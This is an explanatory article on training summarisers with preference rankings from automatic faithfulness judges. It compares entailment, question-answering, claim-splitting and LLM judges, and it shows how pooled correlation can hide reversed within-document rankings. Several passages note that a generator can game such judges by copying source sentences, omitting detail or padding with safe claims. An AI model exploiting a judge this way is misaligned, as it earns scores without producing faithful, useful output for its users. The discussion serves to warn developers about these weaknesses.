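# Training text generators on automatic faithfulness rankings, and how far those rankings can be trusted

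## What it means to train a generator on faithfulness rankings

A text generator is a language model that writes a text from an input text, such as a summary of an article or an answer drawn from retrieved documents. Modern generators write fluently, but their output can contain statements that the input does not support. One way to reduce such errors is to train the generator on rankings. The generator writes several outputs for the same input. An automatic judge, which may be a small classifier or a large language model, scores each output by how well the input supports it. Further training then makes the higher-scored outputs more probable relative to the lower-scored ones.

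The method is cheap because it needs no human labels, but it depends heavily on the judge. If the judge ranks outputs differently from how careful human readers would, the generator learns the judge's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from summarisation.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if the source supports every statement in it. It is factual if every statement is true, whatever the source contains. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses "factual consistency" for the first property and "factual correctness" for the second.

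An invented news item shows the difference. A council approved a £2m flood wall by 7 votes to 4, after a storm damaged 40 homes. A generator might write four candidates, the usual term for alternative outputs from one input:

- A: The council approved a flood wall.
- B: The council approved a £2m flood wall by 7 votes to 4.
- C: The council approved a £2m flood wall by 7 votes to 3.
- D: The council approved a flood wall after a storm destroyed 40 homes.

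A and B are equally faithful because the source supports every word of both, but A leaves out the cost and how the vote went, so it is less useful. C differs from B by one digit, which makes it unfaithful. D is also unfaithful, because it describes damage as destruction.

Suppose the reporter miscounted and the real vote was 7 to 3. C is then factual but still unfaithful, and B is faithful but false. B is still the right output for a summariser. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models keep to this rule. It used pairs of documents that matched except for one central claim, which either agreed or conflicted with what the models had learned. When asked directly for a summary, all 22 model versions tested were 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points less faithful to the conflicting document than to the agreeing one, often without signalling to the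 reader that the claim had changed.

Researchers disagree about whether true additions should count as errors. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separates intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic errors, which add material the source does not contain. C and D are intrinsic errors. Adding that the vote took place on a Thursday would be an extrinsic error, even if the council did meet on a Thursday. Maynez and colleagues would accept such an addition if it were true and improved the summary. Few additions in their data would qualify, since over 90% of the extrinsic errors were also false.

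### Why imitation leaves unsupported statements probable

Developers usually train a summariser by imitation. Each training document comes with one reference, a summary that a person wrote, and training adjusts the generator to make that reference as probable as possible. The generator writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a whole summary y for a document x is a sum over its tokens:

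log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

The training loss is the negative of this sum for the reference. Nothing in it depends on whether the document supports the summary.

Even reference summaries often contain details that the document does not support. XSum, a standard dataset of BBC articles, uses each article's introductory sentence as the reference summary of the rest, and journalists put details in that sentence that appear nowhere else in the article. When Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators check 500 XSum articles, 76.9% of the references contained unsupported words.

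*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) explains how such references train a generator to make up facts. Kang and Hashimoto sorted 300 headlines from Gigaword, a headline-writing dataset, by hand and found that 35% required facts missing from the text. One headline about a Microsoft release ends with the word "Thursday", though the text names no day. A generator cannot work out the day, but the loss grows without limit as the probability it gives a reference approaches zero, so the safest course is to keep some probability on every weekday. Whenever the generator then writes one of them, it has made it up. Headlines of this type also had a much higher average loss than fully supported ones (34.3 against 20.5), so a good part of the training loss comes from examples that encourage the generator to make up facts.

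Cleaner references would help, but they would leave another weakness. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. If the reference for the flood-wall story is B, writing "3" for "4" and writing "backed" for "approved" each change a single token. The loss penalises each change according to how improbable the reference token was, regardless of how the change affects the meaning.

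Training also differs from use in a way known as exposure bias. During training, the generator always continues from the reference text, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can lead to others. Li and colleagues list exposure bias among the causes of unfaithful output, along with references that diverge from their sources.

### Why the generator's probabilities do not order its outputs

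Training a generator to imitate references gives it no direct practice in comparing two outputs when neither is the reference. As *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out, an ideal generator with zero loss would give the reference all the probability and every other summary none, so it would not rank the other summaries. Many references per document would ease the problem, because good summaries would appear more often than poor ones and the probabilities could follow those frequencies. But most datasets have only one reference per document, as *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) observes.

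Liu and colleagues tested BART, a widely used summarisation model, on news articles. They compared the best and worst of BART's own candidate summaries for each article, as scored by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference summary. BART gave the better candidate the higher probability in 54.8% of cases, where chance would give 50%. They also varied the width of beam search, the standard method of looking for a probable output, which extends a fixed number of partial texts in parallel. Raising that number from 4 to 100 lowered BART's ROUGE-1 score from 44.29 to 42.79, even though the search considered more candidates.

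ROUGE measures resemblance, so these figures do not settle how well probability tracks faithfulness. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) provides some evidence. On XSum, the summaries that beam search ranked first for a small LLaMA model averaged 86.1 on AlignScore, an automatic faithfulness measure. Those ranked second averaged 85.3, and randomly sampled ones averaged 67.3. Probability therefore helps distinguish the top summaries from random samples by faithfulness, but gives very little information about which of the top two is better. Because these are averages, either summary in an individual pair may score much higher than the other, and the generator can learn from a ranking of such pairs.

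Zhao and colleagues named their remedy sequence likelihood calibration. Likelihood calibration is further training that makes a generator's probabilities for its candidates follow a given quality ranking. It differs from the calibration of stated confidence, which means that statements made with 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time. A generator could correctly rank B above C by giving them probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, though neither number estimates the chance that the summary is correct. A generator can also have calibrated confidence without ranking candidates well. Liu and colleagues note that a generator which always spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would be perfectly calibrated in its confidence but useless for writing. Both kinds of calibration can improve together. Liu and colleagues' ranking-based training cut the error in token-level confidence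 on news summaries from 0.41 to 0.27, but the trained model remained overconfident, with an average confidence of 67% and an accuracy of 43%.

### The procedure from start to finish

Training starts from a generator that can already do the task. For each source document, the generator writes several candidates, usually by beam search or random sampling. Because these are its own outputs, training targets errors it actually makes. One exception is *TrueBrief* (2026), which pairs a hallucination-free summary with a synthetic one that contains deliberately inserted errors.

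The judge then scores each candidate against the source. *Calibrating Likelihoods towards Consistency in Summarization Models* (Zablotskaia, Khalman and colleagues, 2023) uses as its judge an entailment model, which is a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. The judge has 11 billion parameters, and the generator it helps to train has 500 million. Suppose such a judge gives flood-wall candidate A a score of 0.98, B 0.95, C 0.62 and D 0.40.

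Sorting the scores produces the ranking A, B, C, D. This discards the size of the differences, which is convenient when two judges use different scales, because their rankings can still be compared. But sorting also ranks outputs whose scores differ only by noise, so A is now above B, although a careful reader would call them equally faithful.

The next step is to select preference pairs, each made of a better and a worse candidate for the same source. Four candidates yield six possible pairs, and they are not equally instructive:

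| Pair | What separates the two candidates |
|---|---|
| B over C | One wrong digit |
| B over D | An exaggerated verb, and different details |
| A over C, A over D | An error, but also the amount of detail |
| A over B | Nothing that bears on faithfulness |
| C over D | Which of two errors the judge scores as worse |

A generator could satisfy the ranking "A over C" by learning to check the vote or to leave votes out. Zablotskaia and colleagues sample their pairs uniformly, while Ye and colleagues create two closely worded summaries of each document, score them with two automatic measures, and keep the pair only if the same summary scores higher on both.

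Training then raises the probability of the higher-ranked candidate relative to the lower-ranked one, using a ranking loss or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model. Training commonly includes some anchor of this kind, because a generator trained on the ranking alone can lose its ability to write. The candidates and their scores can be prepared once, before training, which makes this simpler to run than reinforcement learning, where the generator must keep producing new outputs during training.

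After training, one test is whether the generator's probabilities follow the ranking, and another is whether its new outputs are faithful. Both are needed because a generator may order old candidates correctly and still write unfaithful new ones. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) runs the first test on five fixed candidates per input. It sorts them by average log-probability per token, so that short candidates gain no advantage, and compares the resulting order with the target order. When candidates come in pairs, the corresponding measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred output has the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examines ranking accuracy but explicitly does not recommend it as a measure of model quality.

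The other test is therefore whether the generator's new outputs are more faithful, according to people or to a held-out judge (one that played no part in training). Zablotskaia and colleagues show why independence matters. On XSum, the share of summaries that their entailment model accepted rose from 49% to 80%, but that model had also supplied the training scores. Crowd workers, who did not know which system had written each summary, found a smaller rise, from 67% to 85% on a sample of 100 articles. The human result is better evidence, and the gain is still large.

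### From resemblance to support

The current procedure comes from two 2022 methods, though earlier researchers had used entailment scores as rewards in reinforcement learning and to choose among finished summaries. BRIO, by Liu and colleagues, ranked candidates by their ROUGE similarity to the reference. SLiC, by Zhao and colleagues, instead computed similarity to the reference from the generator's own internal representations. Both improved on imitation on the measures their developers cared about. On news articles, BRIO raised BART's ROUGE-1 score from 44.29 to 47.78, and the trained model gave the better of two candidates the higher probability in about 80% of cases.

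But resemblance to a reference is a poor guide to faithfulness. *BRIDO* (2025), a later variant of BRIO, notes that a higher ROUGE score does not necessarily mean less hallucination. Suppose the reference for the flood-wall candidates is worded exactly like B. C then shares 11 of its 12 words with the reference and has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.92, while A, which contains no error, scores 0.67. Training on that ranking would teach the generator to prefer a summary with a wrong vote count to one that gives no count.

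Zablotskaia and colleagues kept the SLiC procedure and replaced similarity with the entailment score, which compares each candidate with the source and needs no reference. In their comparison on XSum, BRIO had a higher ROUGE-1 score than PEGASUS, the model it started from, but a lower entailment score (50% against 54%). Part of that fall may come from the lower-case text of the BRIO outputs they used. Their own method moved the other way: entailment rose steeply while ROUGE-1 dropped from 44.0 to 38.2. Some drop is to be expected when the references themselves contain unsupported details. The same crowd workers accepted only 60% of the XSum references as fully supported, fewer than for the summaries of either the original or the retrained generator. (Maynez and colleagues, whose annotators marked individual words, had found far fewer references faithful.)

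Dropping the reference also removed a check on omissions. A reference worded like B favours B over A because B includes the cost and the vote, but an entailment score doesn't reward including them. Maynez and colleagues warned that such a score is easy to game, since a document always entails its own first sentence, and they advised pairing it with a reference-based measure. This problem did not appear on XSum, where crowd workers' average quality rating rose from 2.96 to 3.43 out of 5 after the entailment-based training. But an XSum summary is a single sentence, so a generator has little room to raise its score by leaving things out.

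## Choosing an automatic judge of faithfulness

Zablotskaia and colleagues judged faithfulness with an entailment score. Other automatic judges compare answers to questions, measure similarity between texts, verify claims one by one or give the whole task to a large language model. These judges differ in accuracy, price and form of output. The form of output matters a great deal for a ranking, because a judge that answers only yes or no leaves many candidates tied, while one that returns a decimal orders almost every pair, even when the difference in scores is meaningless.

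### Entailment models

To judge a summary with an entailment model, a developer supplies the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. The model estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The developer uses the entailment probability as the score.

Early attempts to judge faithfulness with entailment models went badly. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) recount in *SUMMAC* that one group found re-ranking summaries with such a model could increase the number of errors, and another measured an accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing. Laban and colleagues traced the problem to length, since most entailment datasets consist of single sentences and models trained on them failed on whole documents. In one example, a model gave a three-sentence summary an entailment probability of 0.91, although nothing in the document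 supported the summary's last sentence.

Their method, SummaC, compares sentences instead. It splits the document and the summary into blocks, usually of one sentence each, and runs the entailment model on every combination. For the same example, the results form this matrix:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
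| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, which is the best support that any one document sentence provides, and averages these values. With Eᵢⱼ for the entailment probability of summary sentence j given document sentence i, and N summary sentences, the score is

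(1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

One mistaken high value can decide a column's score, so a second version uses all the values in the column. It sorts the values into 50 bins of equal width, and a small trained layer turns the resulting histogram into a score for that summary sentence. This raised balanced accuracy on six datasets from 72.1% to 74.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful outputs that a judge accepts and the share of unfaithful outputs that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

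Comparing single sentences works well for errors that one source sentence can expose, such as a wrong figure, but badly when a summary sentence combines facts from several places, because no single source sentence supports all of it. Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, therefore compared each summary sentence with 512-token chunks of the source. They asked a language model whether each chunk implied the sentence, and turned the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" into a score. On television scripts averaging about 6,000 tokens, their method reached an AUC of 76.1, compared with 50.9 for SummaC. AUC measures how often a faithful summary sentence scores above an unfaithful one, and chance gives 50.

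Newer classifiers accept much longer premises. MiniCheck, a widely used one with 7 billion parameters, can read 32,000 tokens. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses it in the standard way, making a yes-or-no judgment of whether the entire source supports each summary sentence. The summary's score is the share of sentences that are supported, so a three-sentence summary can have only four scores and a one-sentence summary only two.

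If the source is too long even for that, a developer can retrieve the relevant parts first. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, converted every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the source sentences closest to each summary sentence. They added a few neighbouring sentences for context, scored the summary sentence against each resulting snippet, and kept the highest score. On legal judgments, going from no neighbours to two on each side raised the average AlignScore of the same summaries from 0.36 to 0.64, so anyone ranking candidates this way should use the same setting for all of them.

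Mujahid and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the summaries in seven ways intended to keep them faithful. MiniCheck's scores barely changed, except when the rewriting used a negation to express a fact. AlignScore's scores fell sharply on paraphrased legal summaries, so a ranking by AlignScore could put one faithful summary well below another because of its wording.

### Question answering and similarity

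A question-answering judge uses one model to write questions from the summary and another to answer them from the source, then checks whether the source's answers match the summary's. For flood-wall candidate C, the question might be "What was the vote?", to which the summary's answer is "7 to 3" and the source's is "7 to 4". The mismatch reveals the error, although scoring by word overlap would still give two-thirds credit. The exaggeration in candidate D is harder to catch. If the question is how many homes the storm destroyed, a model reading the source may well answer "40", which matches the summary. These judges are therefore better at catching wrong names and numbers than wrong verbs.

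Some of them, such as QuestEval, also write questions from the source, to test whether the summary left anything out. B can then rank above A because it covers more of the source, which may be desirable but is separate from faithfulness. The scores are averages over questions, so small differences may only reflect which questions the model wrote.

Judges that use question answering are also slow. In a speed test by Laban and colleagues, two of them processed 23 and 34 documents a minute, while SummaC processed more than 430. On the television scripts, QAFactEval, a stronger question-answering judge, reached an AUC of 73.5, close to the chunk method's 76.1, but took six times as long.

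Embedding similarity is much cheaper and much weaker. BERTScore, the best-known measure of this type, finds for each output token yᵢ the most similar source token xⱼ and averages the similarities over the n output tokens:

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(yᵢ, xⱼ)

BERTScore can detect a change of topic, but its score barely moves when a digit changes, because "3" and "4" occur in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. It almost never produces a tie, so it would rank B and C on very little evidence. In tests by Lattimer and colleagues, BERTScore's AUC averaged 71.4 over nine datasets and was 49.5, no better than chance, on one set of XSum summaries. Their largest entailment model averaged 88.1.

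Word overlap is a more informative measure of faithfulness if a model first removes the unsupported words from a claim. In *Evaluation of Faithfulness Using the Longest Supported Subsequence*, Mittal, Schick and colleagues (2023) trained a model to do this and measured how much of each claim remained. Direct word overlap between claim and source had no correlation with human ratings (−0.03), while overlap between the claim and its trimmed version had a correlation of 0.46. The score therefore depends on how well the model trims. When it failed to delete a false time of death, the claim received a perfect score.

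### Splitting an output into claims

One sentence can contain several facts, so some judges split the output further. A language model rewrites it as short standalone claims, and a judge checks each one. *HalluScan* (2026) calculates faithfulness with the common formula, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims.

A judge of faithfulness must check the text against only the source. The judge in *HalluScan* also uses general knowledge, and the four claim-checking tools in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) check claims against external sources. Such judges measure factuality, or a mixture of factuality and faithfulness. In the miscounted vote example, they could prefer candidate C to candidate B.

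Splitting the output into claims can isolate a wrong detail in an otherwise correct sentence and show it to the developer. But if the splitter drops the connection between two claims, the judge misses any error in that connection, such as an invented cause. Splitting takes one model call, and checking usually takes another for each claim. These extra calls may not help much. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 split the statements in 12 detection tests, and the average scores of ten judges changed by no more than half a point. Their test items were already short, though, so splitting might help more with long summaries.

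Dividing by the number of claims also lets padding hide an error. If one of three claims is wrong, the score is 0.67. Adding two correct claims raises it to 0.80 without fixing the error. Longer outputs can also score lower, when they add detail rather than safe filler. *TrueBrief* found that faithfulness scores fell as responses grew longer. It averages faithfulness with a completeness score, which offsets the advantage of very short summaries.

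A stricter rule is to take the minimum, so that one unsupported statement makes the whole output unfaithful. This follows the definition of faithfulness but compounds the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 10% of supported sentences would reject 41% of fully faithful five-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9⁵), if its mistakes were independent. Error rates of that size are realistic. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared five open models with a human annotator. The best, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the weakest on up to 29%. The paper also found that human labels for whole summaries often follow the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the minimum. A developer may have to choose between the rule that fits the definition and the one that fits existing human labels.

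### Large language models as judges

A large language model can do all of this in one prompt. The simplest request is for a score. In G-Eval, the method of Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), GPT-4 turns the criterion into a list of evaluation steps, works through them and gives a score. Whole-number scores would produce many ties, so G-Eval weights each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the model assigns to it:

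score = Σₛ s × p(s)

If the model assigns 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the weighted score is 4.40. A split of 62% and 38% gives 4.38. The weighting breaks the tie, but a gap of 0.02 is unlikely to reflect a difference in faithfulness. A single score also doesn't show where the error is.

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) instead asks the model to judge each sentence, giving a short reason and one of nine categories: seven types of error, "other error" or "no error". The summary's score is the share of sentences with no error, so a one-sentence summary can only score 0 or 1. On FRANK, a collection of 2,246 news summaries with human error labels, GPT-4's sentence judgments reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. For whole summaries, FineSurE's correlation with human scores was 0.83, about the same as G-Eval (0.84) and the much cheaper SummaC (0.83), so its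 advantage on that dataset was in locating errors.

GPTRank, another method from 2023, shows the model all the candidates at once and asks for an explanation followed by an ordering. This can make small differences between candidates, such as "7 to 3" versus "7 to 4", easier to notice. It also saves money, because the model reads the source only once. With a 6,000-token source and four 100-token candidates, one list takes about 6,400 input tokens, while four separate checks take 24,400. But an ordering doesn't show whether a candidate won clearly or narrowly, and unless the prompt allows ties, the model has to rank one of two equally faithful candidates higher. The candidates' order in the prompt can also affect the result. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which used rankings by language models to compare six sources of summaries, excluded each model from judging its own output.

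A language model can also judge a text by how probable it finds it, without generating anything. BARTScore uses the average log-probability per token that a summarisation model assigns to the candidate, given the source. GPTScore does the same with larger models and adds an instruction naming the quality to be judged. This method takes a single pass through the model, but some hosted models do not provide the probabilities it needs. It detects many inventions because they are improbable given the source, but it also penalises unusual wording and can miss plausible errors. Because the score is continuous, differences in wording directly affect the ranking. In the legal summaries that Mujahid and colleagues tested, BARTScore fell after nearly every kind of rewriting, and on FRANK its correlation with human scores was 0.72, lower than SummaC's.

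### Two judges on the flood-wall candidates

Suppose the flood-wall source has two sentences, one about the vote and one about the storm. The table shows illustrative scores that a SummaC-style entailment judge and a claim-splitting judge might give the four candidates.

| Candidate | Entailment by vote sentence | Entailment by storm sentence | Entailment score | Supported claims | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
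| A: wall approved | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| B: £2m, 7 votes to 4 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| C: £2m, 7 votes to 3 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| D: storm destroyed 40 homes | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

The entailment judge ranks all six pairs, including A and B, which are equally faithful. D's low score is partly an accident. Even if D correctly said "damaged", this judge would probably still score it low, because supporting it would still take both source sentences.

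The claim judge orders only four pairs. It correctly leaves A and B tied, but the tie between C and D depends on how the splitter counted claims. If it had counted the votes for and against as separate claims, C would have scored 3 out of 4 and moved above D.

Ties become more common as the generator improves. If a yes/no judge accepts a share p of all candidates, two random candidates receive different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when the judge accepts half of them and 18% when it accepts nine in ten. Candidates for the same source tend to succeed or fail together, so their verdicts usually differ even less often. Ranking candidates by the judge's probability instead of its verdict avoids the ties but brings back the meaningless differences, unless the developer also sets a minimum gap between the two probabilities.

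### Training a small judge on a large judge's verdicts

Running a large model on every candidate takes a lot of compute, but a smaller model can be trained on its verdicts (distillation). *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) applies this to summaries. Ten models summarised documents from seven domains, including news, meetings and medicine. Llama-3-70B then labelled every summary sentence using the FineSurE prompt, giving a reason and an error category. The resulting dataset, FineSumFact, contains 102,640 document-summary pairs. Oh and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B, which is about one-ninth the size of Llama-3-70B.

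After learning from a 70B teacher model, the small model improved its balanced accuracy on human-labelled test summaries from 57.4% to 73.4%. The same small model reached 69.8% when trained on human labels, and the teacher reached 77.3%. The teacher-trained model had 95% of the teacher's accuracy and took 4.9 seconds per summary, compared with the teacher's 15.8.

The comparison with human labels is uncertain because fewer than 6,000 summaries had them. When Oh and colleagues trained the student on a quarter of the automatic labels, its accuracy was 71.6%, but with half of them it was 69.4%, slightly below the model trained on human labels. Differences of two or three points are evidently not stable. The student was also poor at naming the type of error, with an accuracy of 27.8%, compared with 14.3% for guessing among the seven types. Because a student is likely to repeat its teacher's mistakes,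 the teacher is a poor choice of held-out judge for a generator trained on the student's scores.

More recent work shows that a student can outperform its teacher if it has another source of correct answers. Si and colleagues trained FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter judge, on explanations written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2. They discarded every example in which DeepSeek's verdict contradicted the dataset's existing label, and filtered the rest for useful explanations and variety. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and explanations that led a weaker model to the right answer. FaithLens averaged 86.4 over 12 tests, compared with 56.3 for the untrained model and 84.4 for DeepSeek. Without the filtering, FaithLens averaged 81.2.

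### How accurate current judges are

The 12 tests in *FaithLens* are the 11 detection datasets in LLM-AggreFact plus HoVer, which requires combining several pieces of evidence. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the faithful and unfaithful classes. F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms.

| Judge | Average macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8B) | 86.4 | $0.10 |
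| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 80.7 | not reported |
| AlignScore (0.4B) | 75.6 | not reported |

A metric with a good average can still do badly on a particular kind of text. AlignScore reached 92.2 on one dataset but only 45.7 on summaries of CNN news articles.

The quality of the labels also matters. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the data because earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the original items were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. On the original LLM-AggreFact, *HalluGuard* (2025) reports balanced accuracies between 76.5% and 77.6% for four quite different judges, including MiniCheck and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

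In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues, in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested a newer kind of judge. A decision model writes no text and only returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. On 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries and other answers written from supplied material, two decision models called jev and Perplexity Decider matched gpt-6-sol, a large general-purpose model. All three had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%. Checking the whole set cost $0.09 with Perplexity Decider and $10.97 with gpt-6-sol. (GPT-5.2 had scored higher on the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, but those items are single claims, which are probably easier to judge than whole responses.)

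The two judges have equal scores but tend to make opposite errors. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the faithful ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. A ranking depends on how these errors combine when two outputs are compared. If one output is faithful and the other is not, and the judge's errors on them are independent, either judge would order the pair correctly about two-thirds of the time. Most of the remaining pairs would be ties. Perplexity Decider would accept both outputs in 30% of pairs, and gpt-6-sol would reject both in 27%. Either judge would rank the unfaithful output higher in less than 2% of pairs. With yes/no verdicts, judge errors therefore mostly reduce the number of pairs the developer can use and seldom reverse their order.

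Some apparent false alarms may be errors that the human annotators missed. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined two older summary datasets on which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had agreed with the labels in 86% to 89% of cases. Where both models contradicted the label, reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on one dataset and 55 of 63 on the other. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have influenced them. But Zhang and colleagues found something similar. In summaries that people had labelled faithful, all five of their judges flagged the same 78 sentences, and an annotator confirmed 61 of them as unfaithful. Small differences between the best judges on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of which is better.

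### Which judge to use

For sources of a few thousand tokens, such as news articles, a small specialised classifier that reads the whole source is the sensible starting point. FaithLens and MiniCheck match or nearly match large models at a fraction of the price. SummaC is still useful where even a 7-billion-parameter model is too expensive, but it is less accurate than newer classifiers.

For long sources, a developer can split the text into chunks, use retrieval, or use a large model with a long context window. On the television scripts, GPT-4 beat the best chunk-based model that Lattimer and colleagues compared it with (a macro-F1 of 78.0 against 73.9), but it cost $102 to run on 52 scripts. Prices have fallen since 2023, which favours the large model. But few long-document datasets have human faithfulness labels, so a developer working with contracts or transcripts should label a sample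 before trusting any of these judges.

The choice of judge also depends on which errors are likely. If most are wrong names, dates or amounts, claim splitting is a good choice, and question answering is a slower alternative. Exaggeration, false causes and facts combined from distant passages call for a judge that processes the whole source at once, preferably one that gives a reason for each sentence. Embedding similarity is unsuitable for any of these.

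Ranking eight candidates for each of 10,000 documents takes 80,000 checks. At the prices reported above, these cost about $3 with Perplexity Decider, $7 with FaithLens, $330 with gpt-6-sol and $1,020 with GPT-5.2, and several times more if the judge checks every sentence separately. Two other kinds of detector are harder to fit into such a budget. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) points out that methods that compare several samples from the generator multiply the cost of generation, and methods that read its internal states do not work with models available only through an API.

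At these prices, most summarisation projects are better off using a small judge to score all the candidates and keeping its probabilities so that the developer can set a minimum gap. The money saved can pay for a larger, unrelated model as the held-out judge.

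## Measuring agreement between the judge and human readers

A developer can test a judge before training on it by having people compare pairs of candidates, scoring the same candidates with the judge, and counting how often the two orders match. This takes a few hundred labelled pairs. Published accuracy figures can't replace this test, because a judge can do very well on a benchmark and still rank the candidates for a single document badly.

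### A correlation of 0.97 with every pair reversed

In this example, people and a judge have scored two summaries of each of two documents:

| | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Document 1, first summary | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Document 1, second summary | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Document 2, first summary | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Document 2, second summary | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. With h for the human scores, s for the judge's scores, and h̄ and s̄ for their averages over all four summaries, the pooled correlation is

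r = Σ(h − h̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²) = 0.355 / √(0.370 × 0.3625) = 0.97

A judge can appear to agree well with human readers and still teach the generator the opposite of what they want. Two documents with two summaries each give six pairs of summaries. The judge correctly orders the four pairs that mix the documents, but training uses only the two pairs that compare summaries of the same document. The judge reverses both of these, preferring the second summary where people prefer the first.

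Detection accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. If a score above 0.5 counts as faithful, the judge's labels match the human labels on all four summaries, so its accuracy is 100%. Its AUC is also perfect, because every faithful summary scores above every unfaithful one.

Within-document agreement compares each candidate only with other candidates for the same source. Subtracting each document's average score leaves +0.05 and −0.05 for people and −0.025 and +0.025 for the judge, so the correlation drops from 0.97 to −1.

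Real judges show a milder version of the same gap. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts and compared the scores with stored quality ratings. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the ratings. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have made. Five other judges, tested on 500 prompts, also had higher correlations overall than within prompts. The ratings covered general quality, but faithfulness scores could show the same gap because some documents are easier to summarise faithfully than others.

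A metric that ignores the output can still score well when correlation is pooled across sources. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) examined 26 translation metrics, including one that uses only the source text and so gives every translation of a source the same score. Its pooled correlation with expert ratings was 0.26, which placed it 13th, ahead of BERTScore at 0.20, although its correlation within sources was 0.

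### Why agreement across systems is a different test

Researchers often validate a metric by checking whether it ranks whole systems as people do. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) defines this system-level correlation alongside the summary-level correlation, which is a form of within-document agreement. With hᵢⱼ and sᵢⱼ for the human and judge scores of system i's summary of document j, and M documents, they are:

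- System level: average each system's scores over all documents, then correlate the averages, Corrᵢ(h̄ᵢ, s̄ᵢ).
- Summary level: correlate the scores within each document, then average the correlations, (1/M) Σⱼ Corrᵢ(hᵢⱼ, sᵢⱼ).

Averaging a judge's scores over many documents cancels random errors that can reverse its ranking of a single pair of summaries. Suppose one system's summaries are better than another's by 0.05 on every document, and the judge's score for each summary has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. On one document, the judge scores the better summary higher only 57% of the time. Over 400 documents, its average scores rank the better system first more than 99.9% of the time. Preference training uses the individual comparisons, so only about 57% of its labels would be correct.

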